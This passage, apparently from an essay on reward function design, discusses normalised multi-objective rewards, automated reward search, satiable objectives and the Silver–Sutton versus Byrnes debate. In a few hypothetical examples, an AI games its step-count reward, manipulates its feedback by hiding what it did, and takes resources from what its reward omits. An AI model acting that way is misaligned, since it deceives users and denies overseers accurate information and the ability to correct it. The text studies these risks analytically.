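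Normalising each reward separately does not remove conflicts between them. Suppose three answers each earn one point, two of them for meeting the first criterion and the third for meeting the second. Their normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first criterion and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second. With equal weights, each answer's scores sum to zero, so the method cannot distinguish between the three, although Liu and colleagues say it can. The method also discards the size of differences between answers. With a graded reward for brevity, differences of a few words in one group of answers can count for as much as differences of pages in another.

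Liu and colleagues also found that a model may concentrate on the easiest reward, such as one for short answers, even when that reward has a small weight. They therefore gave the easy reward only when the answer reached a set standard on the harder one, so a short answer earned nothing extra unless it was also correct. This worked better than giving correctness a larger weight, but the method does not help if the test of correctness is easy to fool.

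### Letting a program write the reward

Engineers can also automate the search for a reward function. Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues did this for simulated robots in *Eureka* (2023). The language model GPT-4 wrote reward functions as code, the researchers trained a robot with each one, and GPT-4 revised the code based on the results. Its reward functions did better than ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

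This repeats the arrangement that Singh and colleagues described for evolution, with one search for a reward function and another for behaviour. It has the same limits. The search needs a separate measure of success, and if that measure is flawed, the winning reward promotes the flaw. Booth and colleagues add that such searches usually fix the reward before adjusting the rest of the system. Since the best reward depends on the learning algorithm, they suggest searching for both together.

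### Do more terms make an AI safer?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a system whose reward includes only some of the things people care about, when all of those things compete for limited resources. Under certain conditions, the system keeps taking resources from whatever its reward leaves out, and the overall result becomes arbitrarily bad. On this argument, adding the missing terms to the reward reduces the risk.

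Peter Vamplew and colleagues have argued since 2018 that safe AI has to balance several objectives rather than maximise a weighted sum of them. Suppose a delivery system earns 1 for each parcel and loses 200 for each injury. It would choose a plan that injured one person if that plan delivered 201 more parcels. If the total reward for parcels is capped at 100, no number of parcels can make up for an injury.

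Roland Pihlakas makes a similar case for objectives with a set point, like an animal's need for water. A system that has reached its target has little reason to go to extremes. But stating the target may not be enough to prevent them. He and Sruthi Kuriakose reported in 2025 that language models told to keep quantities balanced often did well at first, then began to increase one quantity without limit. Those models are now more than a year old, and the tests used instructions rather than training rewards, so the results are weak evidence about a system trained on satiable rewards from the start.

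Nick Bostrom raised a more basic objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system that wants exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has them, so it might use enormous resources to recount them. Satiety removes the reason to make more paperclips but leaves a reason to seek certainty. Animals rarely have the power to pursue certainty to this extent.

More terms also mean more weights to get wrong. If the engineer had set the penalty for an injury at 50, the delivery system would accept an injury for 51 parcels, even with the cap. More than half of Booth and colleagues' participants failed to choose four suitable numbers for a tiny grid world, even though they knew exactly what the agent was supposed to do. The three-state example shows that a small error in one term can be enough to produce the wrong behavior. Extra terms are therefore safest when they are satiable,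 or when they take the potential-based form, which leaves the goal unchanged.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed rewards with very many terms. They expect AI to learn mainly from its own experience, using "grounded rewards" based on measurable effects in the world. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. A neural network would choose and combine such signals, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. Silver and Sutton think people could correct a bad reward this way before it did much harm.

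Steven Byrnes replied in 2025 that the proposal leaves the problem of alignment unsolved. An assistant rewarded for the user's step count could persuade the user to attach the step counter to a dog. A user who noticed would complain, and the reward would change. But a more capable system could also earn reward by influencing the feedback, for instance by hiding what it had done. In *Reward Function Design: A Starter Pack*, Byrnes calls a large space of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" if every reward in it leads to a dangerous AI, in which case a clever way of choosing among them would not help.

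The disagreement is partly about timing. Silver and Sutton's approach suits mistakes that appear early, when the system is still too weak to prevent correction. Byrnes worries more about mistakes that appear late. He accepts that engineers may have to find the best strength for each term by trial and error, and notes that people also differ in the strengths of their drives. But he first wants a theory that identifies a set of rewards, at least some of which are safe.

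Byrnes thinks such rewards are possible because human social instincts seem to be an example. *Reward Function Design* treats these instincts as proof that an agent can learn from rewards without becoming ruthless. They are good evidence for agents with human abilities who grow up among other people, but weaker evidence for a much more powerful AI, since people with ordinary social instincts have sometimes become ruthless once nobody could stop them.
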